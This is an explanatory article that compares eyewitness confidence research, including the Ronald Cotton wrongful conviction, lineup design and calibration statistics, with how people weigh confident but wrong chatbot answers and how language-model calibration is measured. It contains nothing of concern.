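# Eyewitness confidence research and how people weight confident but wrong AI answers

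## A confident witness and a confident chatbot

Eyewitness confidence research, a branch of forensic psychology, studies how well a witness's certainty about an identification predicts whether it is right, what raises or lowers that certainty for reasons unrelated to memory, and how much weight jurors give it. Psychologists began testing police identification procedures in the 1970s, and DNA evidence later made the work urgent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, note that mistaken eyewitnesses played a role in more than 70% of the 349 convictions that DNA tests overturned between 1989 and 2016. In the 2020s, computer scientists and psychologists began asking similar questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often cannot check the answer on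 the spot and has to judge it partly by how sure it sounds, much as a juror judges a witness.

### Two mistakes

In July 1984 a man broke into the apartment of Jennifer Thompson, a 22-year-old college student in Burlington, North Carolina, and raped her at knifepoint. She deliberately studied his face. Police publicized a composite sketch she had helped make, and an anonymous tip led them to Ronald Cotton, who worked at a nearby seafood restaurant. Three days after the attack a detective showed her photographs of six men. She hesitated for nearly five minutes, by Wixted and Wells's account, and then said, "I think this is the guy."

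The Appeal's *How Witness Identifications Send Innocent People to Prison* retells the next few moments from the memoir Thompson later wrote with Cotton. The detective repeated her word "think" as a question, and she answered that it was him. He asked whether she was sure, and she said she was "positive." She then asked how she had done, and he told her she had done great. Her words had gone from tentative to absolute after two short questions, before any praise. Accounts of the case tend to blame the praise for her growing certainty, and it probably did contribute.

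Several days later she viewed a live lineup of seven men, in which Cotton was the only one whose photograph she had already seen. In the 1997 Frontline television documentary *What Jennifer Saw*, Cotton's lawyer recalled that she hesitated between numbers 4 and 5, asked to see both again, and chose 5, who was Cotton. The police then told her he was the same man she had picked from the photographs.

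By the trial in January 1985, Thompson was "absolutely sure." The Third Circuit Task Force (2019), a group of judges, lawyers, police and academics convened by a federal appeals court, quotes those words from her testimony. According to The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness Testimony Is Unreliable… Or Is It?* (2015), the jury did not know how unsure she had been at the start. The jurors convicted Cotton, and he was sentenced to life plus 50 years. Before a second trial in 1987, the defense brought another prisoner, Bobby Poole, into court because fellow inmates had heard him claim the crime. Thompson did not recognize him, and a second jury convicted Cotton. In 1995, after Cotton had spent more than ten years in prison, DNA tests cleared him and pointed to Poole, who confessed.

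Thompson's memory of her own certainty had changed as well. In *I Was Certain, but I Was Wrong*, published in the New York Times, Thompson (2000) wrote of the photographs, "I was completely confident. I was sure." Her memoir, published nine years later, included the hesitation again. An honest witness can therefore misreport how sure she was at the beginning, so researchers want police to write down her initial confidence, which is the confidence she states at the first identification, before anyone gives her feedback.

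In a much less serious case, the mistaken source was a chatbot rather than a witness. Dana Yao and her husband used ChatGPT to plan a sunset walk up Mount Misen, on a Japanese island. According to Great Walks, they started climbing at 3 p.m., relying on an answer that the last ropeway down left at 5:30 p.m. The station had already closed when they wanted to descend, and they were stranded at the top. A farmer in Chuzhou, China, lost more when he followed a chatbot's weed-control advice without verifying it and destroyed almost 25 acres of sesame seedlings, according to TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, published in August 2026.

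The public hears about cases like these, and about DNA exonerations, because the answer turned out to be wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often confident answers are wrong. To do that, researchers need situations where they know the truth in advance and can count both the right and the wrong answers.

### How a lineup works

A lineup tests both a witness's memory and the police's theory of the crime. The police place their suspect, in person or in a photograph, among usually five or more fillers, who are people who resemble the suspect and whom the police know to be innocent. The witness then decides whether the offender is in the lineup. The meaning of the witness's decision depends on whether the offender is there, which the police do not know.

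| Witness chooses | Offender present (suspect is guilty) | Offender absent (suspect is innocent) |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | Correct identification | False identification, which looks the same as a correct one |
| A filler | Error that the police can see | Error that the police can see |
| No one | Missed offender | Correct rejection |

Fillers, the people in a lineup who police know did not commit the crime, protect an innocent suspect from guesswork. If a witness picks at random from a suspect and five fillers, she will choose the suspect only one time in six. US police conduct about 75,000 lineups a year, according to The Marshall Project, and witnesses mistakenly choose a filler in 20 to 25% of them.

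Poole appeared in neither of Thompson's lineups, so the only right answer both times was to choose no one. The photo array may not have had any real fillers. The lead detective, Mike Gauldin, told Frontline that the police had received six names, including Cotton's, and had built the array from all six. If so, any photograph she picked would have been of a suspect, and her choice alone could not have shown the police that she was wrong.

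The live lineup included stand-ins, which exposed a mistake by a second woman. She had been raped the same night, and the police believed the same man had attacked her and Thompson. She viewed the lineup after Thompson and picked number 4, an innocent stand-in. The state then prosecuted Cotton only for the attack on Thompson, and the judge kept the jury from hearing about the other case. Cotton later won a second trial because of that exclusion, but by then the second woman had changed her mind and was also identifying him.

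In a double-blind lineup, the officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect and so cannot steer the witness, even by accident. The Third Circuit Task Force recommends this arrangement, and it is one of the five conditions that Wixted and Wells call "pristine."

A question to a chatbot has no equivalent of a lineup filler, a choice known in advance to be wrong. Yao received one closing time and could not tell whether it was right without walking up to the station. Researchers can build such a check into an experiment by using questions whose answers they already know.

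### How a language model answers

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Further training on responses that people prefer shapes both the content and the tone of the answer. Many current chatbots work through intermediate reasoning or search the web before they reply, but they still generate the reply token by token. This process does not guarantee that an answer with a low probability will sound doubtful.

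*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ways to measure how confident a model is. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the scores that the model computes for the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. The chosen letter's share is the model's confidence. This works less well for open questions, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. For those, researchers feed the model's answer back to it, ask whether the answer is true or false, and take the probability of "true." They can also ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure." Most users can only use this last method, and Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that it is less accurate than reading the probabilities.

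### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

So far, "confidence" has referred to three things. *Internal confidence* is the likelihood that a witness's memory or a model's computations assign to an answer before the witness or model says anything about it. *Stated confidence* is the certainty the witness or model expresses, in words or as a number. *Perceived confidence* is the certainty a listener attributes to the speaker, whether or not the speaker stated any.

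Nobody can measure how confident Thompson felt when she looked at the photographs, though five minutes of hesitation suggests that no face matched her memory well. Her stated confidence nevertheless went from "I think" to "positive" within a few sentences. By the trial, her internal confidence had probably risen to match it, since all her later statements indicate that she believed her testimony. Her sincerity did not help Cotton, because a witness who faithfully reports a mistaken belief is still wrong.

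The people listening to Thompson trusted her for reasons that had little to do with how well she remembered a face. Gauldin recalled having "great confidence in her ability to identify her assailant" because she had kept her presence of mind during the attack. Dallas Fry, a juror, remembered how brave she had seemed, and found Cotton guiltier each day he sat there without changing his expression.

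The separation is starker in the ropeway case. As reported, ChatGPT gave only a time, with no percentage or hedge (such as "I think" or "probably") to indicate its confidence. Yet Yao took the answer as certain enough to plan a descent around it. The model's internal confidence is unknown. It could have computed 17:30 as barely more likely than 17:00, or as far more likely, and could have given her the same sentence in either case.

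Steyvers and colleagues illustrate this gap with an invented example in which a model gives option C a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95. The right answer is A. In their experiments, people who read the models' ordinary explanations also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. The participants rated the chance that an answer was right, which is slightly different from how certain the model seemed to them, since a listener can find a speaker completely certain and still not believe him. The two judgments should be similar when the listener knows little about the subject, as most of these participants did on the multiple-choice questions.

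### The argument from lineups to chatbots

The case for borrowing from eyewitness research rests on four premises:

1. Confidence can predict accuracy under known conditions.
2. Those conditions are often missing in practice.
3. Listeners do not adjust enough when they are missing.
4. Rules for collecting confidence can repair this.

The premises depend on one another. Recording confidence carefully achieves nothing if confidence carries no information, and there is little to fix if listeners already discount it properly.

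The argument is contested even for witnesses. In 2015 The Marshall Project described Wixted and Wells as in opposite camps, with Wells accusing Wixted of cherry-picking data to exaggerate the link between initial confidence and accuracy. Two years later they jointly concluded that the link is strong when police follow the right procedures. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) accept that initial confidence has some value, but object to ranking it above everything else in a case and to how other researchers use the exonerations. Wixted and Wells, citing earlier work by Garrett, wrote that most of the witnesses in those cases had started out with low confidence. Garrett and his co-authors reply that the records cannot show this. In 161 trials that ended in a wrongful conviction, 34 witnesses (21%) testified that they had been uncertain at first, and only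 four of the identification procedures had been recorded in full. I think this objection is right, and it limits what we can conclude from Thompson's case, which shows that certainty can grow after a hesitant start but not how common that is.

The other premises have some support too. In 2015 only 13 US states required double-blind lineups and a record of the witness's confidence. On listeners, the Third Circuit Task Force quotes Justice William Brennan repeating the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's remark that hardly anything persuades more than a live witness pointing at the defendant and saying "That's the one!" Her remark is an observation from experience, and testing it takes experiments on jurors. On repair, Wells and Wixted agreed even in 2015 that jurors should consider only initial confidence, provided police had recorded it and run the lineup fairly.

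None of this necessarily applies to AI, and each premise needs to be tested separately there. A witness's confidence comes from her memory of an event, whereas a model's stated confidence is generated text, which training may or may not have tied to the model's underlying probabilities. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence can still be useful. Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and states 95% confidence in the right ones and 85% in the wrong ones. It is far too confident overall, but its stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

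The conditions that make confidence misleading may also differ. A user who types "are you sure?" does roughly what the detective did, but the user can ask again in a new conversation, while Thompson could not go back to the memory she had before the photo array. A juror hears a witness once, after lawyers have questioned her, and then deliberates with eleven others, whereas a chatbot user usually reads alone but can look up the timetable and may learn over months how often the answers are right.

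The two cases probably differ most in their remedies. Police can change how they question a witness and what they write down, but they have to work with the memory she has. An AI developer controls how the model answers and can also retrain it so that its wording follows its internal confidence more closely. The developer could also make every answer sound sure if users turned out to prefer that.

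## How the link between confidence and accuracy is measured

In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court told trial judges to stop inviting jurors to consider an eyewitness's certainty, citing a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" between certainty and accuracy. Wixted and Wells argue that data from the experiments behind such rulings contained a strong link, but psychologists had summarized it with an unsuitable statistic. Researchers disagree about confidence, in both witnesses and language models, partly because they use different statistics.

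Most of the eyewitness data come from mock crimes. Participants watch a staged or filmed crime, such as a theft, and later view a lineup. Some lineups include the offender, and in the others the researchers replace him with someone who looks similar. Participants choose a person or reject the lineup, and then rate their confidence.

### Correlation

Early researchers scored each right decision as 1 and each wrong one as 0, then correlated those scores with the confidence ratings. Statisticians call the result a point-biserial correlation, because one of the two variables has only two values. It can be written as:

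r = (mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p))

Here, s is the standard deviation of all the confidence ratings and p is the share of decisions that were right. A value of 0 means right and wrong witnesses were equally confident on average, and a value of 1 means confidence separated them perfectly.

Studies in the late 1970s mostly found correlations between confidence and accuracy of 0 to .20. They pooled witnesses who had picked someone from the lineup ("choosers") with witnesses who had rejected it. In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler separated the two groups across 30 experiments and found an average correlation of .41 for choosers. Choosers matter most to a court because a witness who rejects the lineup has not identified anyone to testify against. By the usual conventions .41 is a medium to large effect, yet Wixted and Wells list several later articles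 that cite the 1995 analysis as evidence of a weak link.

Juslin, Olsson and Winman argued in 1996 that even .41 might understate the link, because the correlation can be low when calibration is perfect. For example, suppose 100 witnesses each choose someone. Fifty state 60% confidence and 30 of them are right, while the other fifty state 80% and 40 of them are right. Calibration is perfect, but average confidence is 71.4% among the witnesses who are right and 66.7% among those who are wrong. That difference is small compared with the standard deviation of confidence across all 100 witnesses, which is 10 points, so the correlation is only .22.

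Now suppose that 50 witnesses state 10% confidence and five of them are right, while another 50 state 90% and 45 are right. Calibration is still perfect, but the correlation is .80. These witnesses spread their ratings more widely than the first group did, but they are no more honest or self-aware. An experiment in which everyone watches the same video under the same conditions could easily produce a narrow spread.

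The low correlation is still informative, because a juror would learn less from hearing "80%" rather than "60%" than from hearing "90%" rather than "10%." But a correlation of .22 gives no reason to think that a witness who says 80% is wrong more than one time in five. The thesis *Realism of confidence in witness identification of faces and voices* reports a meta-analysis in which correlation and calibration were only weakly related across studies.

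### The calibration curve

A court knows how confident the witness was and wants to know how likely she is to be right. The correlation compares the average confidence of right and wrong witnesses, which is the same problem backwards. Juslin and his colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against confidence instead. For each level of confidence, researchers calculate:

calibration accuracy = correct identifications ÷ (correct identifications + incorrect identifications)

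Researchers plot witnesses' accuracy against their confidence. If witnesses are perfectly calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Brewer and Wells (2006) showed participants a video featuring a thief and a waiter, then tested their memory of both men. Among participants who picked someone from a lineup, 26.6% of those who stated 0 to 20% confidence were right, compared with 84.9% of those who stated 90 to 100%. The correlations between confidence and accuracy in the same experiment were only .32 for the thief and .36 for the waiter, so a reader who saw only the correlations might have wrongly concluded that confidence was uninformative. Confidence was a noticeably poorer guide to accuracy for participants who rejected the lineup.

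Witnesses still seemed overconfident on the curve, and many psychologists described them that way, because people who claimed to be at least 90% sure were right less than 85% of the time.

### Leaving out the fillers

That description depends on what counts as an error. In a calibration study, a witness who chooses a filler is wrong, as she would be in her own mind if she learned the truth. But nobody prosecutes a filler, so no jury hears that the witness was sure about him. Laura Mickes set out an alternative in 2015. Her confidence-accuracy characteristic, as Mickes, in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis and Confidence-Accuracy Characteristic Analysis*, defined it, plots suspect-identification accuracy at each level of confidence:

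suspect-identification accuracy = guilty suspects identified ÷ (guilty suspects identified + innocent suspects identified)

Wixted and Wells constructed a small data set of 30 hypothetical witnesses to show how much the choice of measure can matter. Each witness chooses someone and rates their confidence from 1 to 5. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is .36. With fillers counted as errors, identifications are 80% correct at the highest rating and 33% correct at the lowest. Excluding the eight witnesses who chose fillers raises these figures to 100% and 50%.

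Many published studies reported only calibration accuracy, and many had no designated innocent suspect in the lineups without the offender. Wixted and Wells therefore estimated suspect-identification accuracy with a conversion formula. If a1 is the calibration accuracy, o = a1 ÷ (1 − a1) is the odds of being right, and n is the number of people in the lineup, then:

a2 = o ÷ (o + 1/n)

In a fair lineup of n people that doesn't include the offender, an innocent suspect should attract 1/n of the mistaken choices. The rest fall on fillers and don't harm a suspect. For Brewer and Wells's most confident witnesses, the ratio of correct to mistaken choices, o, is 0.849 ÷ 0.151, or about 5.6. In an illustrative six-person lineup, their suspect-identification accuracy is then 5.6 ÷ (5.6 + 0.167), or about 97%, so they no longer look overconfident.

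The least confident group rises too, from 26.6% to about 68%. If half the lineups contain the offender, witnesses who choose at random will be right in half of their suspect identifications, because they pick guilty and innocent suspects equally often. The higher figure therefore does not mean that hesitant witnesses had excellent memories and underrated them. For the same reason, the points on Mickes's plot need not match the percentages that witnesses state. The plot works just as well with ratings of "low," "medium" and "high," which police are more likely to collect.

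The conversion assumes a fair lineup. If the innocent suspect stood out so much that he attracted half of the mistaken choices instead of a sixth, the 97% would fall to about 92%, and the share of innocent people among those identified would nearly triple. The conversion also assumes that the original figure excludes fillers chosen when the offender was present. Excluding them is the most common practice, and Wixted and Wells report that including them makes little difference.

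Which percentage to use depends on the question. A psychologist studying how well people judge their own memories needs the 85%, while a juror deciding about an identified suspect needs the 97%. The 97% is higher because the lineup's fillers expose most of the mistakes, not because the witnesses are more accurate. A chatbot's answer comes without fillers, so the 85% is the fairer figure to compare with a language model's accuracy.

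### How often the suspect is guilty

In most experiments half the lineups contain the offender. Police lineups may have a different base rate, meaning the share of suspects who are guilty before the witness chooses. Bayes' rule shows how to adjust for this:

odds of guilt after the identification = odds of guilt before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely witnesses are to identify a guilty suspect than an innocent one at a given level of confidence. If half of suspects are guilty (a base rate of 50%), the odds of guilt before an identification are 1 to 1, so an accuracy of 97% implies a likelihood ratio of 97 ÷ 3, or about 32.3. If only a quarter are guilty, the starting odds are 1 to 3, and multiplying by 32.3 gives about 10.8 to 1, an accuracy of 91.5%. If one in ten is guilty, accuracy falls to 78%. The proportion of innocent people among those confidently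 identified therefore rises from 3% to 22%, even though the witnesses' memories and confidence are the same in all three cases.

Low base rates are plausible. Wixted and Wells cite a survey in which more than a third of US crime investigators said they needed no evidence of a person's guilt before putting him in a lineup. They also cite a study of 306 lineups in Northern California in which a witness had identified someone. The police had no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of these lineups and only minimal evidence in another 30%. For Houston, a statistical model of witnesses' choices gives a base rate of 35%, which would lower the 97% to about 95%. That estimate depends on the model being right, and other departments may have different base rates.

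A witness's confidence matters more when the police have less evidence against the suspect. Using data from an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, Wixted and Wells calculated how likely an identified suspect was to be guilty at different base rates, meaning the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty. At a base rate of 30%, the probability was 87.7% after a high-confidence identification and 62.8% after a low-confidence one. At a base rate of 80%, the probabilities were 98.5% and 94.0%, so knowing the witness's confidence would hardly change a juror's mind.

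Even specialists can get this calculation wrong. Wixted and Wells illustrate it with a medical test that detects 98% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy men, in a group where 1% have cancer. They say a man who tests positive has just under a 5% chance of having cancer. But they calculated this using one case per 1,000 men, a base rate of 0.1%. With a base rate of 1%, the chance is about 33%.

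### Measures for language models

To score a language model's confidence, researchers need to know how confident it was in each answer, as a number, and whether the answer was right. They commonly report three measures, which partly overlap with those used in eyewitness research.

**Expected calibration error** comes closest to the calibration curve. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

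ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A score of 0 is perfect. The score reduces the curve to a single number and doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

**The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve**, or AUROC, measures discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Someone draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The nearest measure in eyewitness research is the point-biserial correlation, which also compares the confidence of right and wrong answers.

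Eyewitness researchers also use receiver operating characteristic curves, but to measure how well witnesses tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. The curves plot how often witnesses identify guilty suspects against how often they identify innocent ones, and a larger area under the curve means witnesses distinguish between them better. Mickes reanalyzed an experiment in which participants saw a stranger for either 5 or 90 seconds. Over the same range of false identifications, the area was .098 after the short view and .128 after the long one, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mickes recommends this analysis for policymakers choosing between lineup procedures. She recommends the confidence-accuracy characteristic for jurors, because a high-confidence identification may be just as trustworthy after a brief view as after a long one, even if fewer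 witnesses make one.

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so it doesn't correspond to any of the three eyewitness measures. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers.

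The table shows these measures, and the correlation, for four invented sources. Two are the perfectly calibrated groups of witnesses described above. The last is the overconfident model from the previous section, which states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Correlation | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 70% | Undefined | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
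| Half 60%, half 80%, calibrated | 70% | .22 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Half 10%, half 90%, calibrated | 50% | .80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 60% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The source that always states 70% is an example from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) gives a similar warning about any model that reports its average accuracy for every question. The overconfident model is poorly calibrated, but it is the only one of the four sources whose confidence identifies all its errors. It also has the worst Brier score, so a developer who compared only Brier scores would reject it.

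Like the correlation that Juslin and his colleagues criticized, the AUROC depends on how widely confidence varies. It rises from 0.62 to 0.90 between the two perfectly calibrated groups only because one of them uses a wider range of confidence. A low AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a model overstates its confidence.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, a measure of discrimination, because the percentages that models state are often on the wrong scale even when higher percentages go with more accurate answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a model is in use. The better choice depends on who receives the number. A developer with a large set of marked answers can check how often a model was right when it said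 85% and adjust the figure to match. Someone who reads "85% sure" in a chat will probably take it at face value, so calibration matters more for that person. It is safer to report several measures, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

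Two calibration errors may not be comparable even when they have the same name. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) scores a model's confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question, whereas many researchers score only the option it chose. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that, for the same small models, rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to one changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149, which is enough to make a fairly well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

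### How often the model is right

Base rates affect the accuracy of a chatbot's confident answers, as they do with confident lineup identifications. Suppose the words "very sure" appear in 60% of a chatbot's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If the chatbot answers 900 of 1,000 easy questions correctly, the words will appear in 540 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so its "very sure" answers will be 96% accurate. If it answers 300 of 1,000 hard questions correctly, the words will appear in 180 correct answers and 140 wrong ones, so its "very sure" answers will be 56% accurate.

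In practice, the likelihood ratio would probably change with difficulty too. *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) found that calibration varied with task difficulty when witnesses identified faces and voices. Keeping the ratio at 3 shows that changing the questions is enough by itself to change how likely a "very sure" answer is to be correct.

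A model can have a good calibration score overall and still be overconfident on hard questions. If a developer tests the model on all 2,000 questions together, 720 of its 880 "very sure" answers are right (82%), as are 480 of the other 1,120 (43%). The developer could have the model state 82% instead of "very sure" and 43% otherwise, and its calibration error on the whole test would be almost zero. But someone who asked only hard questions would see "82%" beside answers that were right 56% of the time.

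## When a witness's confidence predicts accuracy

In 1995 Sporer, Penrod, Read and Cutler advised experts to tell jurors that a witness's confidence was only one sign of accuracy, and far from a perfect one. Twenty years later Wixted and four colleagues advised jurors to consider how certain a witness was at the first identification and to disregard her certainty at trial. Three of those colleagues, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund, quote both passages in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* (2017) to show how far opinion had moved. In the 1970s, when most studies found correlations between confidence and accuracy close to zero, few psychologists would have agreed with either piece of advice.

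Psychologists had changed how they analyzed the experiments more than they had changed the experiments themselves. Wixted and Wells asked for the raw data from the 30 experiments behind the 1995 average correlation of .41 between confidence and accuracy for witnesses who chose someone. Only three data sets survived, with correlations of .25, .51 and .36. Wixted and Wells replotted them as suspect-identification accuracy, which leaves out choices of fillers. Averaged across the three experiments, this accuracy was 61.4% at the lowest confidence and 97.0% at the highest.

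Wixted and Wells gathered 20 studies of adults who had viewed lineups intended to be fair and had rated their confidence within five minutes. They pooled the 15 studies that used a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Suspect identifications were 97.1% correct when witnesses stated 90 to 100% confidence, and 63.7% correct when they stated 0 to 20%. Guessing would usually have given about 50%. Across the studies, the high-confidence figure ranged only from 94.2% to 99.7%, while the low-confidence figure ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%.

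The 15 studies are not entirely independent. Many came from Neil Brewer's laboratory in Australia, and one used some of the same participants as another. Wixted and Wells also had to read many of the percentages off published graphs and convert them, assuming that witnesses mistakenly choose an innocent suspect no more often than any filler. That assumption could be wrong in a single study if the innocent suspect happened to look more like the offender than the fillers did, but these errors should roughly cancel out across 15 studies.

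### Why confident witnesses are usually right

Wixted and Wells explain the link with signal detection theory, a model psychologists use for many kinds of recognition. Each face in a lineup matches the witness's memory to some degree. Innocent faces usually match weakly and the offender's face usually matches strongly, but the two ranges overlap. The witness chooses the best match if it passes a threshold, and says she is sure only if it passes a higher one.

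In their numerical example, 37% of tests with the offender's face produce a correct high-confidence identification, and only 2% of tests with an innocent face produce a false one. At low confidence, the figures are 13% and 9%. If the two kinds of test are equally common, 95% of high-confidence identifications are correct, compared with 59% of low-confidence ones. The gap arises because few innocent faces match the witness's memory strongly enough to pass the threshold for high confidence.

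This explanation assumes that the witness relies only on the strength of the match. If she hears that another witness chose the same man, she may reasonably become more certain, but her confidence then partly reflects what she heard. If she has seen the suspect's photograph before, his face will feel familiar because of the photograph, and she may not realize it. The rules for a good lineup are meant to exclude these influences.

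### The five pristine conditions

Wixted and Wells took their five "pristine" conditions from recommendations that Wells and five other psychologists published in 1998.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The lineup has only one suspect | A witness who guesses always lands on a suspect, so police never see the mistake |
| The suspect does not stand out | A witness picks the only person who fits her description |
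| The witness hears that the offender may not be there | A witness assumes that one of the faces must be right and picks the closest |
| The officer in charge does not know who the suspect is | The officer steers the witness or reacts to her choice, perhaps without meaning to |
| The witness states her confidence immediately | Later events change how sure she is, and how sure she remembers having been |

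The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a suspect may resemble the offender in ways that the witness's description leaves out. Researchers test a lineup by giving that description to people who did not see the crime and asking them to find the suspect. If they can, the suspect stands out from the fillers, but the test can miss a resemblance that the description doesn't mention. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a man who looked strikingly like him. He had become a suspect because he resembled a composite sketch that the victim had helped make, so he was likely to match her memory whether or not he was guilty. A tip about a composite had also led police to Ronald Cotton. When a suspect is found through a composite, Wixted and Wells want the fillers to resemble it too.

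Police can undermine the third condition before the lineup starts. Quinlivan and colleagues found in 2012 that witnesses who had been led to expect the offender in the lineup made more mistaken identifications, and were more confident in them, even though they then heard the standard caution. A detective could easily create that expectation by phoning a witness to say the police have caught the man. Wixted and Wells know of no workable safeguard against this.

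The fourth condition also affects what police write down. In an experiment by Rodriguez and Berry, people acting as lineup administrators recorded every choice when they didn't know who the suspect was, but often failed to record choices of fillers when they did know. In a 2012 survey, 37% of US police agencies said they wrote no report if the witness did not identify the suspect. The missing reports matter because witnesses choose fillers more often when the suspect is innocent.

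The evidence for the five conditions is uneven. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that, apart from unfair lineups, researchers had not studied in detail how violating each condition affects the accuracy of high-confidence identifications. The case for recording confidence immediately rests mainly on experiments in which feedback inflated witnesses' confidence, which the next section covers.

### When the suspect stands out

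Wetmore and colleagues (2015) compared fair and biased lineups. Participants watched a mock crime and saw a six-person lineup either immediately or 48 hours later. In the biased lineups, an innocent suspect who moderately resembled the offender stood out from the fillers. Among witnesses who gave the highest of seven confidence ratings, suspect identifications were 100% correct in fair lineups and 80% correct in biased ones. At the second-highest rating, the figures were 96% and 75%.

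Colloff, Wade and Strange (2016) showed participants an offender with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. Only the suspect had the feature in the unfair lineups, while in the fair ones either everyone had it or the researchers had covered it up. High-confidence identifications were about 86% correct in the fair lineups and 66% correct in the unfair ones. Even the 86% was well below the usual 95% or so, and Wixted and Wells could find no obvious reason for the gap.

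Other unfair lineups also reduced accuracy at high confidence, though not always by as much. In two experiments where the innocent suspect resembled the offender more closely than the fillers did, high-confidence identifications were 85% and 88% correct. When Mickes, Flowe and Wixted used a photograph of the offender as the innocent suspect, with slight changes to his hair color, skin tone, nose and face shape, accuracy at high confidence fell to about 70%.

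Witnesses in these experiments may not have misjudged their own memories. Horry and Brewer found that people became more confident in a choice as the other faces became less like the offender. Charman, Wells and Joy similarly found that adding fillers who looked nothing like the offender made witnesses more confident in identifying an innocent person who resembled him. If a witness bases her confidence on how much better one face fits than the rest, poor fillers will raise it even though her memory is no better. She did not choose the fillers and cannot easily correct for their effect.

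### Confidence in real police lineups

Laboratory witnesses know that nobody will go to prison because of their choice. Real witnesses may behave differently, but researchers can't count their correct identifications without knowing whether the suspect is guilty. Fillers provide an indirect check. In a fair six-person lineup, witnesses who remember nothing should pick the suspect only one time in six. If confident witnesses pick him much more often than that, they probably recognize him.

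Klobuchar, Steblay and Caligiuri studied lineups in four police departments in Hennepin County, Minnesota. In 26 cases, a witness quickly identified a stranger and expressed absolute certainty. Of those identifications, 25 were of the suspect, compared with the four or so expected from guessing. When witnesses were less certain, about 60% of their identifications were of the suspect. The researchers didn't test whether the lineups were fair, although department policy required similar-looking fillers.

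The Houston Police Department study was larger and partly designed to examine confidence. In 2013, robbery division officers showed witnesses 348 lineups of strangers without knowing which person was the suspect. Witnesses who chose someone described their identification as "positive," "strong tentative" or "weak tentative." *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the counts in the second and third columns below. The other two columns are rough calculations from those counts.

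| Confidence | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Innocent suspects expected | Rough accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 | 3.4 | 95% |
| Medium | 28 | 33 | 6.6 | 76% |
| Low | 15 | 54 | 10.8 | 28% |

The calculation assumes that an innocent suspect is no more likely to be chosen than any one of the five fillers, so he should attract one-fifth as many mistaken choices as they do together. Wixted and Wells did a similar calculation for the high-confidence witnesses and got 96%, because they rounded the expected number of innocent suspects down to 3. The method overestimates the number of innocent suspects chosen, since witnesses chose some of the fillers from lineups that contained the offender. This matters most at low confidence, where filler choices were common. In a signal detection model that allowed for this, estimated accuracy was about 97% at high confidence and closer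 to 50% at low confidence.

These figures are model estimates, not direct counts of correct identifications. The model also had to estimate the proportion of suspects who were guilty (35%) from the same choices it was fitted to. Cohen, Starns and colleagues point out in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt* (2020) that without that proportion, nobody can meaningfully estimate how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty.

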